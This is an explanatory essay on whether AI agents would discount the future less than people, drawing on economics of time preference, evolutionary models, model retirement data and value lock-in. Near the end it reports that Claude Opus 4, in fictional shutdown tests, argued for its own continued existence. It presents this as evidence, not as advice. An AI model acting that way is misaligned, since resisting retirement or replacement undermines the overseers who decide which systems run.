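# Would AI agents be more patient than humans?

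## What it means for an agent to be patient

Patience is the willingness to give up something now for a larger benefit later. Economists study it as part of intertemporal choice, which covers saving, schooling, diet and every other decision whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times. AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal through many steps on behalf of a person or organisation, called the principal, and they now face such decisions too. An agent that invests a company's reserves has to weigh returns this quarter against returns in later years, and if it is more patient than its principal, it will make different choices than the principal would have made.

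It is not obvious whether AI agents would be more patient than people. Software does not age, which seems to be a reason for it to wait, but its developer may soon switch it off, which seems to be a reason not to. The word "patient" can also describe several different things. An agent that turns down $100 today for $150 next year may value next year as highly as today. Or it may be confident that it will still be running to collect the money, have an objective that extends to next year, or have worked out what the larger sum will buy. The choice alone does not show which of these explains it, and a change that strengthens one may not affect the others.

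### Four sources of patient behaviour

Pure time preference means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, not because it is uncertain or because one expects to be richer by then. In *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) distinguish it from "time discounting", their term for caring less about a future consequence for any reason. Low pure time preference is one source of patience. Suppose a soldier in a trench cares about tomorrow's comfort exactly as much as tonight's, though he has a one-in-ten chance of dying before tomorrow night, ignores everything after the end of the week and is hopeless at planning. Offered one cigarette tonight or two tomorrow, he still waits, because a 90% chance of two is better than a certainty of one.

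The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an agent dies, is switched off, is altered or loses what it has saved. A low hazard rate can make even a pleasure-seeker wait. Consider the case of a man who gives next week's pleasures only 80% of the weight of today's, cares about nothing beyond the end of the month and never plans. If a bank that always pays offers him $100 now or $150 in a week, the $150 is worth $120 to him today, so he waits. If half of such promises failed, it would be worth only $60, and he would take the $100.

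An agent's horizon is the time beyond which outcomes no longer affect its choices. This differs from discounting, which gives distant outcomes less weight but not zero. Suppose a landowner discounts the future by 4% a year, faces a further 4% yearly chance of losing her land, and is bad at planning. A forester tells her that an oak wood planted today will be worth a hundred times its cost in fifty years. After both discounts, the wood is still worth nearly twice its cost to her, so she plants it. If she had a ten-year horizon, she would have given that future value no weight.

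The remaining source of patience is the ability to foresee consequences and plan for them. A thief who expects to be arrested any day and cares about nothing past the weekend may still spend two days studying the guards' rounds when he could grab the cash box by the door now. He waits because he can see how two days of watching would get him into the safe.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

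The standard way to put numbers on delay goes back to a five-page article by the economist Paul Samuelson in 1937. It multiplies the value of each future outcome by a weight that depends only on the delay. With exponential discounting the weight after a delay *t* is

D(t) = e^(−ρt)

where e is about 2.718 and ρ is the discount rate, the percentage by which value falls for each unit of delay. At 5% a year, an outcome one year away keeps about 95% of its value and an outcome thirty years away about 22%. Samuelson himself called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave this way, as Frederick and colleagues point out, but economists adopted the formula anyway for its simplicity and its likeness to compound interest. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems on rewards, uses a discount factor (γ) for much the same purpose.

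Experiments on people and animals often fit a different curve better. Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and shallow over long ones, and its usual formula is

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where k sets the steepness. The discount rate at delay *t* is then k/(1 + kt), which starts at k and falls towards zero.

The practical difference is whether an agent sticks to its plan as time passes. Frederick and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but also prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow. The table shows these choices for a hyperbolic agent with k = 0.2 per day and an exponential agent with a discount rate of 5% per day. Both values are far higher than anyone would apply to a pension, and are used only to make the arithmetic easy to see.

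| Days until the $100 is due | Hyperbolic: value of $100 | Hyperbolic: value of $110 a day later | Exponential: value of $100 | Exponential: value of $110 a day later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 77.9 | 81.5 |
| 0 | 100.0 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 104.6 |

A month ahead, the hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the $110. Five days before the first payment it is indifferent, and after that it prefers the $100, even though only the time left until the payments has changed.

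The exponential agent cannot switch in this way. If the $100 is *s* days away and the $110 comes a day later, they are worth 100e^(−ρs) and 110e^(−ρ(s+1)). The ratio of the second value to the first is 1.1e^(−ρ), which does not depend on *s*. An agent with a rate below about 9.5% a day therefore prefers the $110 however far off the payments are, and an agent with a higher rate always prefers the $100, so even a very impatient exponential agent is consistent.

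Consistency depends on the discount rate staying the same as time passes. An agent that discounts at 1% this year and 5% next year will change its earlier plans, even though each year it applies the same rate to all delays.

Present bias, the extra weight people give to the immediate present, leads people to break their plans, as hyperbolic discounting does. People who expect this may use a commitment device, such as a savings account that stays locked until Christmas. There is less evidence that people actually change their minds than the standard account suggests. The experiments that Frederick and colleagues cite, on humans and pigeons, mostly compare near and far choices made at the same time. It is natural to infer that the same person would switch a month later, but most of these experiments don't test this directly.

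### Why the risk of loss works like a discount rate

An agent may discount the future without any pure time preference. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), illustrate this with a blackbird that waits for raspberries to ripen on a bush that a flock of crows may strip first. If the crows have a constant chance *r* of arriving per unit of time, the berries survive until time T with probability e^(−rT), and the bird should value a crop worth V at e^(−rT)V. This is exponential discounting with the hazard rate *r* as the discount rate, even if the bird cares about tomorrow's meal as much as today's.

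In economics, the idea comes from *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965), which weights a consumer's enjoyment at each future age by the chance of living to that age. A later article, *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, leaves out pure time preference and discounts only by survival probabilities.

Where both are present, they add. With pure time preference ρ and hazard rate h, a benefit V due at time T is worth

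V × e^(−ρT) × e^(−hT) = V × e^(−(ρ+h)T)

Suppose an agent has a pure time preference of 1% a year, faces a hazard rate of 2% a year and is due 100 units in 30 years. Time preference alone reduces the present value of those units to about 74. The agent has about a 55% chance of surviving the 30 years, which reduces the value further, to about 41. An agent that faces no danger but has a pure time preference of 3% a year would also value the units at about 41, so nobody could tell the two agents apart from this choice.

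If the danger is removed, the agent that had discounted for risk now values the 100 units at 74, while the agent with the 3% time preference still values them at 41. The equivalence also fails when the benefit does not depend on the agent's own survival. A mother who saves for her daughter has no reason to discount the money for the risk of her own death, as long as her daughter will receive it.

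People's responses to risk are easy to mistake for impatience. Frederick and colleagues report an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma in which 82% of respondents preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. When each payment had only a 50% chance of being paid, 39% preferred the immediate one. Much of the immediate payment's appeal seems to have been its certainty.

Some economists and biologists have also tried to explain hyperbolic discounting by hazard. If the hazard falls over time, distant prospects lose value at a lower rate than near ones. Peter Sozou reached a similar result in 1998 by assuming a constant but unknown hazard. The longer a payoff survives, the more likely it is that the hazard was low all along.

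Dasgupta and Maskin object that neither account explains a change of mind. In their example, someone in February would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but wants to postpone once April arrives. If the hazard varies with the calendar, the hazard between those two dates is the same whether she considers it in February or in late March, so she has no reason to switch. On Sozou's account, she should be even more determined to finish on 1 April, because by then she has learned that the hazard is low.

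One explanation for preference reversals is that payoffs may arrive early. Suppose a blackbird can choose between raspberries and a richer crop of blackberries that ripens later. At first the blackberries look better, partly because they might ripen ahead of time. Each day without ripe fruit makes early ripening less likely for both bushes, which lowers the expected value of the blackberries more because the crop is bigger. At some point the bird does better to switch to the raspberries. An observer would see a preference reversal, even though the bird is responding sensibly to new information about when the fruit will ripen.

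### When poor foresight passes for impatience, or for patience

*Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) presents a model in which agents have no pure time preference but still appear to discount the future. It introduces the model with the example of a driver who hits a large pothole because it looked small from a distance. His mistake doesn't show that he cares little about the next few seconds.

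Each agent in the model estimates the worth of a future reward by imagining it, and the mental picture is right on average but noisy. The agent knows this, so it blends the picture with its general expectation about rewards of that kind, and leans more on the general expectation the noisier the picture is. If noise grows in proportion to delay, the average estimate of a reward whose true worth is u comes to

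μ + D(t)(u − μ), with D(t) = 1/(1 + αt)

where μ is the worth of a typical reward and α is the ratio of the noise added per period to the real variation among rewards. D(t) is the hyperbolic formula again, with α in the place of k. Suppose typical rewards are worth nothing and α is 0.1 per year. A reward worth 100 that lies ten years off will then seem, on average, to be worth 50.

These agents also reverse their preferences, because they see a reward more clearly as it gets closer. But they have no reason to use a commitment device, because they trust their later judgment more than their present judgment. Better information, more experience or more time to think would change their behaviour.

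An experiment by Tommy Blanchard and Benjamin Hayden fits the model well. Monkeys doing an abstract choice task on a computer behaved as if they discounted rewards by 10% per second, but the same monkeys showed very little discounting in a foraging task with matching delays. They probably understood the foraging task and not the abstract one, since their concern for the future is unlikely to have changed between the two.

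Gabaix and Laibson stress the cases in which poor foresight looks like impatience, but under their formula it can also look like patience. If a typical reward is worth 100 and a particular one only 40, the average estimate of that reward from ten years away is 70. An agent that estimates 70 may hold out for a reward that a better forecaster would not have waited for.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes temporal preference, which is how much an agent's valuation depends on when an outcome occurs, from the time horizon, which it defines as the moment at which someone assesses the results. In the paper's experiment, a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. When the horizon was one to five years, only the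 six-month option could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year option in 47% to 53% of cases. Its answers depended largely on the order of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

Half of those answers would count as very patient on a test of patience, but the models gave them because they failed to notice a deadline. Of the 30 models that Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared, only frontier models chose coherently in 95% to 100% of cases, and the smaller Claude models in that frontier group did so with a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. Choosing the larger, later sum is therefore weak evidence of low pure time preference unless the agent has also shown that it can turn the sum down when waiting is pointless.

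### Why saving does not reveal time preference

Saving looks like patience made visible, but how much an agent saves also depends on what its savings earn and on what it expects to own later. A two-period example shows how far these can pull apart. Assume that consumption has diminishing returns, so that an extra unit is worth half as much to an agent that already consumes twice as much. (Formally, utility is the logarithm of consumption.)

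An agent with no pure time preference weights two periods equally. If it earns 100 in each period and savings double in between, it will consume 75 now and save 25. If it instead earns 200 in the second period and the return is zero, it will borrow 50. An agent that gives the second period only 80% of the weight of the first, but expects no income then, will save 44. This agent saves the most despite having the strongest preference for the present, because it would otherwise have nothing to live on in the second period.

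Laboratory choices between sums of money have the same weakness. Someone who takes $100 now over $200 in ten years may be very patient but believe she can invest the $100 at more than about 7% a year. If she can borrow and lend freely, she should pick the sum with the higher present value at the market interest rate, however patient she is. Inflation and the expectation of being richer later can also make her prefer the earlier payment.

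Frederick and colleagues find nearly all of these complications in one study by Uri Benzion, Amnon Rapoport and Joseph Yagil. The respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, and Benzion and colleagues asked them to accept a later payment from an institute that was "financially solid" but "temporarily short of funds". Frederick and colleagues think the answers might show no pure time preference once they are adjusted for inflation, doubt about payment, interest and expected wealth. Researchers can correct for some of this. Gretchen Chapman measured both which amounts of money her subjects chose and how much satisfaction they drew from different amounts. She found substantially lower discount rates for satisfaction than for dollars.

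## Why humans discount the future

### How steeply people discount

Economists have run dozens of experiments to measure how fast people discount the future. In most of them, participants choose between a sum of money soon and a larger sum later. A researcher can estimate a person's discount rate by raising the later sum until their choice changes. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled the published results and found a mean rate of 80% a year, which fell to 33% when they corrected for publication bias.

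The correction is this large because researchers treat odd results unequally. Noisy experiments sometimes produce rates at or below zero and sometimes very high ones. A negative rate looks like a mistake, so researchers tend to leave it out. Nobody knows how high a rate must be to be implausible, so the high ones stay in and pull up the average. The corrected figure is still rough. The correction requires a measure of each estimate's uncertainty, and fewer than two-thirds of the estimates came with a usable one. Matousek and colleagues also acknowledge that unrecorded differences between experiments could create a false impression of bias.

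Even 33% is very steep. At that rate, $100 due in a year is worth $75 today, and $100 due in ten years is worth less than $6. At 2% a year, which is closer to long-run interest rates after inflation, the ten-year payment would be worth $82. Someone who discounted every dollar at 33% would have almost no reason to pay into a pension. Many people save for old age, so the experiments probably reflect something besides a stable attitude to the future, such as doubt about being paid or a shortage of cash that month.

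Discount rates also differ between studies, sometimes by orders of magnitude. People are more patient about money than about their health, or about other rewards used in experiments, such as holidays and kisses from film stars. One likely reason is that people can shift money through time by borrowing and saving, which they can't do with these other rewards. People are also more patient when the choice concerns something unpleasant, perhaps because they dread waiting for it. Whether the rewards are real or hypothetical makes no systematic difference. Rates are higher in laboratory experiments than in field experiments, and higher in experiments that use only students than in those with a broader mix of people. Comparing a machine with students in a laboratory therefore means comparing it with an unusually impatient group.

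Researchers usually measure present bias with β, a number that multiplies the value a person gives to anything that is not immediate. A β of 1 means no present bias, and a lower β means more. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) combined 86 studies and estimated β at 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. It found more present bias for effort, such as dull tasks that subjects can do now or later, than for money, but less than for things that people consume. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles and also found that people are present-biased on average, with large differences between studies.

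Present bias for money is real but small. At a discount rate of 33%, a dollar received a year from now is worth about 25 cents less than a dollar today. Present bias of β = 0.94 would account for only 6 of those cents, so the rest needs another explanation.

### Mortality and ageing

The simplest explanation is that people die, and natural selection could have led them to discount the future for that risk. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) shows that if each individual's risk of death were independent of everyone else's, selection would favour individuals who discount at the mortality rate plus the rate of population growth. Growth matters because a child born later, into a larger population, makes up a smaller share of it. If a danger such as a drought or an epidemic strikes many people at once, selection favours a rate higher than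 this sum, and the discounting may no longer be exponential.

These rates are far too low to explain the experiments. If the hazard were constant through life, a life expectancy of 45 years would correspond to a hazard rate of about 2.2% a year, and a life expectancy of 20 years to 5%. Mortality could therefore explain discounting at roughly market interest rates, but little of the 33%.

Ageing adds to the effect because it makes the later years of life worse as well as less certain. A man of 40 who saves money for his eighties may be too frail by then to travel on it. He would have reason to spend more of it early even if he were sure to reach 90.

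A machine can face something like mortality, because its owner may switch it off. A 5% chance of this each year lowers the value of a later reward as much as a 5% chance of death does. The parallel with ageing is weaker, because a program may become obsolete but does not wear out over the years as a body does.

### Natural selection and the half-related child

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derives a discount rate from how people pass on their genes. Suppose a mother can go without something now so that her daughter will have more when she reaches her mother's current age. The daughter will then have the same prospects of surviving and having children as her mother has now, so a given benefit would help either of them equally. But the daughter has only a one-in-two chance of inheriting a rare gene that her mother carries. A gene that inclines mothers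 to save for their daughters will therefore spread only if the daughter gains more than twice what the mother gives up.

Let T be the length of a generation, p the rate of population growth and i the yearly return on savings. The mother's sacrifice just breaks even when

e^(iT) = 2e^(pT), so that i = (ln 2)/T + p

Rogers sets p, the population growth rate, to zero because the human population hardly grew through most of its history. With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the discount rate is 2.4% a year. A generation of 28 years would give 2.5%. Rogers rounds the 2.4% to "about 2 percent", which he considers a reasonable match for the long-run interest rate after inflation.

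The halving comes from the change of recipient, not the wait. Rogers finds no reason for the mother to discount a benefit to herself merely because it is delayed, as long as the population is not growing. A benefit to a grandchild counts for a quarter as much as the same benefit to her, whether it arrives in 45 years or in 60.

A benefit to the mother's future self counts in full and a benefit to her daughter counts for half, but the mother still passes her savings on because in 28 years she will be old and probably past having children. A woman who never aged would have no need to pass her savings on, so the benefit would never be halved. On this view, people discount the future because they age, and relatedness only determines how much is lost when the mother hands the savings over.

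The argument does depend on ageing, but it also depends on how closely parents and children are related. The ln 2 in the formula disappears if children are genetically identical to their parents. A creature that aged but reproduced by copying itself could hand down its savings without any loss, and in Rogers's model the long-run rate would fall from 2% to the rate of population growth.

Ageing accounts for most of the discounting over shorter delays. Rogers also built a fuller model in which a saver does not know which relative, if any, will end up with the benefit. Using birth records from nineteenth-century Utah, he calculated that selection would favour a woman of 20 discounting at 5.9% a year over the first five years, 5.0% over the next five, then 1.2% and 0.7% over the two five-year periods after that. At these rates, a benefit due when she is 40 is worth about half as much to her as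 the same benefit now. The early rates are high because the number of children she can still expect to have is about to fall. For delays of more than fifty years, the rate settles near 2% at every age.

Death rates made little difference to these results. Rogers got almost the same curve with life expectancies of about 20 and about 80 years. He had assumed a population of constant size, in which shorter lives must be matched by higher birth rates, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

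The woman's discount rate falls with delay, but she will still keep to her plans, because each rate is tied to a period of her life rather than to its distance from the present. At 20 she applies the same rate to her late thirties as she will at 30, so the relative value of two benefits in those years never changes. This kind of discounting therefore doesn't explain why people abandon their diets.

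Robson and Szentes (2008), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, a comment with the same title as Rogers's paper, accept his general approach but reject the 2% interest rate he calculated. A woman of 20 with a newborn daughter could save until the daughter is 20, and a woman of 30 with a newborn daughter could save until the daughter is 30. Each should save only if her savings would at least double by then, which takes a return of 3.5% a year for the younger mother and 2.3% for the older one. No single market interest rate can make both women break even, so there is no reason for the rate to settle at 2%.

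Robson and Szentes also find a mistake in how Rogers counts descendants. His measure treats all children as equally valuable to the spread of a gene, but children who inherit more will do better than their poorer siblings. In their example, parents who followed his measure would save too little. His derivation of the 2% also leaves out the chance that the daughter dies before she receives anything. The close match between his figure and real interest rates may therefore be a coincidence.

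Later models disagree about how patience should change with age. Rogers expected people to discount delays of five to ten years slowly as children, very fast as young adults and at a moderate rate after that. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) likewise finds that the young may be "too impatient" and the old "too patient". But in *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers*, the discount rate is probably U-shaped over life, with children and the old the least patient. Because the models disagree about children, it's hard to put much weight on their predictions of how impatient people should be.

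None of these models applies directly to a machine, which has no genes to pass on and gets its preferences from its designers and its training. Even if something like natural selection acted on machines, the halving would not occur when descendants were exact copies.

### Not knowing how great the danger is

The risk of dying before a reward arrives leads to exponential discounting if the hazard rate (the risk of death per unit of time) is known and constant. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers someone who doesn't know the rate and so has to average the chance of receiving the reward over every possible rate.

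Let λ be the unknown hazard. As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, Sozou assumes an exponential prior, which means that a low hazard is more likely than a high one and that the likelihood falls off smoothly as the hazard rises. If the mean of this prior is k, then

D(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ

= (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

In the first line, e^(−λt) is the chance that the reward survives until time t if the hazard is λ, and the other factor is the likelihood of that hazard. The result is exactly the hyperbolic formula, and its steepness is the expected hazard.

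The table compares someone who knows that the hazard is 10% a year with someone who only expects it to be 10% on average.

| Years of delay | Value of 100, hazard known | Value of 100, hazard uncertain | Yearly discount rate at that delay, hazard uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 9.1% |
| 10 | 36.8 | 50.0 | 5.0% |
| 30 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 2.5% |
| 100 | 0.005 | 9.1 | 0.9% |

The two people value a reward delayed by one year almost equally. If the delay is a hundred years, the reward is nearly worthless to the first person, but the second still gives it 9% of its value because there is some chance that the hazard is tiny.

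The exact hyperbola depends on the exponential prior. Other priors give other curves, but the discount rate still falls with delay as long as the person is unsure how large the constant hazard is. As the tax-return example showed, though, this uncertainty does not explain why people break their plans.

Doubt about being paid also doesn't easily explain why the measured rates are so high. At a 33% discount rate, a subject values a payment in one year at 75% of its face value. For doubt alone to explain this, the subject would have to believe that one in four such payments will fail, which seems like a lot for a university laboratory. To limit the effect of doubt, some experimenters also move the earlier payment into the near future, so that both payments are equally uncertain and equally inconvenient to collect.

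This explanation applies equally to machines because it depends on what an agent believes, not on what it is made of. An agent that doesn't know how long its owner will keep it running should discount hyperbolically if its beliefs about the hazard rate, meaning its risk of being shut down per unit of time, follow the distribution Sozou assumes. If the owner told it the true hazard rate, and that rate was constant, it should switch to exponential discounting.

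### Seeing the future poorly

In Gabaix and Laibson's model, agents look impatient only because their forecasts are noisy. Reducing the noise should therefore make an agent look more patient without changing its preferences.

In the earlier example, α, the ratio of forecasting noise to real variation among rewards, was 0.1 per year, so a reward ten years away seemed to be worth half its true value. If the agent imagines the future ten times, with independent errors, and averages the results, the noise variance falls to a tenth, α falls to 0.01, and the same reward seems to be worth 91% of its true value. An economist who saw only the agent's choices would conclude that it had come to care more about the future.

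Much of the evidence that Gabaix and Laibson collect fits this account. People who score higher on intelligence tests discount less, and patience increases from pigeons to rats to humans. People procrastinate less on tasks they have experience with. They also choose more patiently when a question describes an investment than when it offers money now or money later. Older people tend to discount less than younger ones, but people whose minds are declining discount more.

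Correlations like these have other possible explanations. Clever people may earn more and so run short of cash less often, and patient people may study longer and do better on the tests. Experiments that change how well someone can think are more persuasive. Drinking alcohol or having to keep something else in mind makes people less patient. In an experiment by Alex Imas and colleagues, subjects divided a task between the present and a later date, and those who had to wait an hour before deciding chose more patiently than those who decided at once. The extra time had little effect on their decisions about other things, which suggests that they had thought the task through rather than simply calmed down.

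The model also helps explain why someone may be patient about money and impatient about health. Several studies have found that people's discount rates in different areas of life are only weakly related, which would be surprising if each person had a single attitude to the future. If discounting depends on forecasting, we should expect this weak relationship, because people forecast some things better than others.

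This explanation has the clearest consequences for machines. A machine that forecasts better than people would look more patient, even if it cared no more about the future than they did. This would hold only in areas where its forecasts were better. An agent that predicts electricity demand well but knows little about farming might turn down a quick profit on a power contract and still not see why anyone would leave a field fallow.

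### Conflict within the person

The remaining explanation treats impatience as a disagreement between a person's present and future selves. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 for a problem in social planning, and David Laibson applied it to individual behaviour in 1997. It is usually called the β-δ model, and its weights are

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every later period t

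Here δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor, and β measures present bias. Value drops sharply between now and the next period, then declines at a steady rate, whereas a hyperbolic curve flattens gradually.

Suppose someone has a β of 0.75, about the average for rewards other than money, and a δ so close to 1 that it makes no difference over a few days. She can have a pleasure worth 100 on Friday or one worth 120 on Saturday. On Monday both lie in the future, so she values them at 75 and 90 and plans to wait. On Friday the first is immediate, so she values it at 100 and the second still at 90, and she takes the first. She will break such a plan whenever the later pleasure is worth less than a third more than the earlier one. With a β of 0.94, the average for money, the threshold would be about 6%.

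The gap between money and other rewards makes sense if people are biased towards immediate experience. A person who receives $100 today usually spends it over the following days or weeks, so taking the money early brings little immediate pleasure, whereas a person who receives a slice of cake can enjoy it right away.

If the β-δ model is right, some people who know about their own bias should be willing to pay for a commitment device. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that people in experiments show at most a weak desire for commitment and will pay little or nothing for it. This fits their own model, but it does not rule out present bias, because people who don't realise they will give in later have no reason to commit themselves in advance.

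Both accounts may be partly true. Better forecasting explains why thinking for an hour makes people more patient, but it is a less convincing explanation for the smoker who knows exactly what cigarettes do, has thought about it for years and still lights another one. *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Netzer, 2009) offers a possible evolutionary account. In its model, natural selection makes feelings respond most strongly where choices come up often and mistakes are dangerous, which can set a person's short-run interests against her long-run ones.

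A machine has no obvious reason to share this conflict between earlier plans and later choices. If its designer gives it a single exponential discount factor, it has no present bias (β = 1), and its choices on Friday are consistent with its plans on Monday. Training could still introduce present bias, because a system that learns to imitate people's choices may also imitate the ones they regret.

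## Whether agents that do not age and can be copied have reason to be patient

People discount the future partly because they age and die. Software does not age, and its owner can back it up and run as many copies as the hardware allows. It therefore seems to face a very low hazard rate, which would give it little reason to discount. Each step of this argument is partly right, but how much patience it supports depends on what has to survive for the agent to benefit from waiting. That could be anything from a single run of the program to the goal it was working towards.

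### How long ageless software stays in service

Gibson (2023) argues in *Synthesizing Methuselah* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities comparable to a person's, could be ageless. Its hardware would wear out, but someone could replace it or move the program to another machine, which nobody can do for a brain. Gibson uses the Greek myth of Tithonus, whom Zeus allowed to live forever but not to stay young, to distinguish agelessness from immortality. Ageless software, by contrast, would stay in perfect condition until somebody cut the power.

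Designers could also program an agent to shut down irreversibly after a certain date or number of tasks. If an agent knew its shutdown date and faced no other danger, it would have no reason to discount a reward due before then, even one due the day before. It should ignore any reward due after the shutdown if it has to be running to benefit.

Companies have so far kept commercial models in service for only a short time. The website endoflife.date, which tracks when companies withdraw their software, lists 20 of Anthropic's Claude models with retirement dates up to 30 November 2026. Their median time in service is 536 days, about a year and a half. OpenAI had shut down 29 of its listed models by late November 2026, and their median is also 536 days.

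These medians are rough. They leave out models still in service, some of which will have been available for a long time when they are retired. GPT-4o, for example, came out in May 2024 and will stay available until January 2027. They also leave out preview models, which OpenAI may withdraw with as little as two weeks' notice. A model can also be withdrawn from one service but remain available in another. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after its release, but other companies' programs can use it until April 2027.

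The hazard rises steeply with a model's age. Of the 20 Claude models, two left service within a year of release, 16 in their second year and two early in their third. A constant hazard with the same median, 536 days, would be about 47% a year, some twenty times that of a person with 45 years left to live. Because the hazard rises, an agent that could collect a reward only while its model was in service should barely discount a reward six months away but give almost no weight to one three years away. Its discount rate would rise with delay, the opposite of hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls.

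AI models age in the sense an insurer would use, because their risk of being retired rises with the time since their release. This is due to competition from newer models, not wear. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new releases, according to its *Model deprecations*, and may now be retiring them sooner. The first Claude models, released in March 2023, lasted about 20 months, while the five released between February and September 2025 lasted 12 to 14 months.

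### What happens to retired weights

Retiring a model does not destroy it. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers that anyone with the file and enough hardware can run. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi points out in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this may make the models' preservation depend on Anthropic's survival. He thinks the company could also have arranged for someone else to take over the weights if it closed.

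In its deprecation policy, OpenAI sets out how much notice customers get and makes no promise about the weights. But when the company withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would keep the weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, LatestLY reported.

A stored model is fairly safe, but it can't do anything until someone runs it again. Anthropic hopes to make its past models available again at some point. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but, in the one notable exception so far, still lets paying users talk to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised the same for other models, because the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

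Suppose an agent's stored file has a 2% chance of being lost each year, which gives it an 82% chance of still existing in ten years. If there is then only a 10% chance that anyone will run it, an agent that needs to be running in ten years should put its chances at about 8%. Even if the file were certain to survive, those chances would rise only to 10%.

### What has to survive

Suppose a principal asks an agent to breed drought-resistant wheat, which will take ten years. The program run that starts the work may end that same evening. If the agent's goal requires that run to continue, a harvest in ten years is worth nothing to it. But if the goal requires only that somebody grows the wheat, the agent can leave good notes for a later model and has good reason to choose the slower, better breeding plan.

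The table shows what 100 units due in ten years would be worth to agents that differ only in what has to survive.

| What the goal requires | What would end it | Hazard rate per year | Value of 100 due in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| This run continues | The task finishes | Gone within days | 0 |
| The model is in service | The developer retires it | 47% | 0.9 |
| The weights exist | The developer fails or deletes them | 3% | 74 |
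| A successor model shares the goal | A successor has a different goal | 7% | 49 |
| Someone, somewhere, pursues the goal | Everyone abandons it | 1% | 90 |

Only the 47% figure comes from data, and it is based on the assumption that the hazard is constant. The 3% and 1% figures are guesses. The 7% figure is based on the assumption that a new model replaces the old one every 536 days and has a 90% chance of sharing the old model's goal.

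Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 provide some evidence about which of these matters to current models. In fictional scenarios where it was about to be taken offline and replaced, the model argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. This suggests that the survival of its values made some difference, though the model may not behave the same way in a real situation.

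### How long a goal could last

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values for millions of years. People could store a whole AI mind that holds the values and ask it to judge new situations, which would settle many cases that a written constitution leaves open. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to find and repair damaged bits, would keep the stored mind exact. If copies were kept in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy them all.

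Agents acting on an exact record may still depart from it, because they have to keep learning. If an AI system holds its goals separately from its knowledge, for example as an explicit formula, it can learn without changing them. People's values seem instead to be spread across many habits and intuitions. If the same is true of AI systems, new experiences may shift their goals.

Forethought's remedy is to start a fresh copy of the original system for each important decision and tell it only what it needs to know. Several copies given different information could discuss the question, and a vote among systems with different backgrounds could cancel out random drift. If each of five voters had an independent one-in-ten chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority had drifted would be less than 1%. The vote would not help if the same experience had changed all five in the same way.

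The claim about millions of years also depends on two large assumptions: that developers have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend, and that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and defend an institution that pursues the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. No such institution protects the wheat-breeding project, and the agent's principal could cancel it at any time.

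### Copies as perfect relatives

Copying also removes the discounting that Rogers derived from the half-relatedness of mother and child. If a descendant's chance of inheriting a given rare gene is r instead of one half, his formula becomes

i = ln(1/r)/T + p

where T is the length of a generation and p the rate of population growth, as before. For a perfect copy, r is 1 and only p remains.

In *Evolved Preferences*, a mailing list post, the economist Hanson (1997) applied this reasoning to the distant future. He drew on an article in which Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that asexual reproduction selects for investors who discount the future as little as possible, dislike risk and hold beliefs close to the truth. He argued that once beings can exchange information without sexual reproduction, the longer outlook of asexual reproduction should win out. He expected a future of "very patient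 risk-averse asexual Bayesians", where Bayesians are those who revise their beliefs according to the rules of probability.

Another member of the list asked whether the difference came from sexuality, mortality or both. Hanson answered that it came from sexuality alone, because an individual's death makes no difference to evolution if another with the same essential traits takes its place. He later said he thought the same analysis applied to immortal beings, beings that clone themselves and beings that design their offspring. If he is right, the argument from immortality overemphasizes lifespan, because a short-lived program that leaves perfect copies has as much reason to be patient as one that runs forever.

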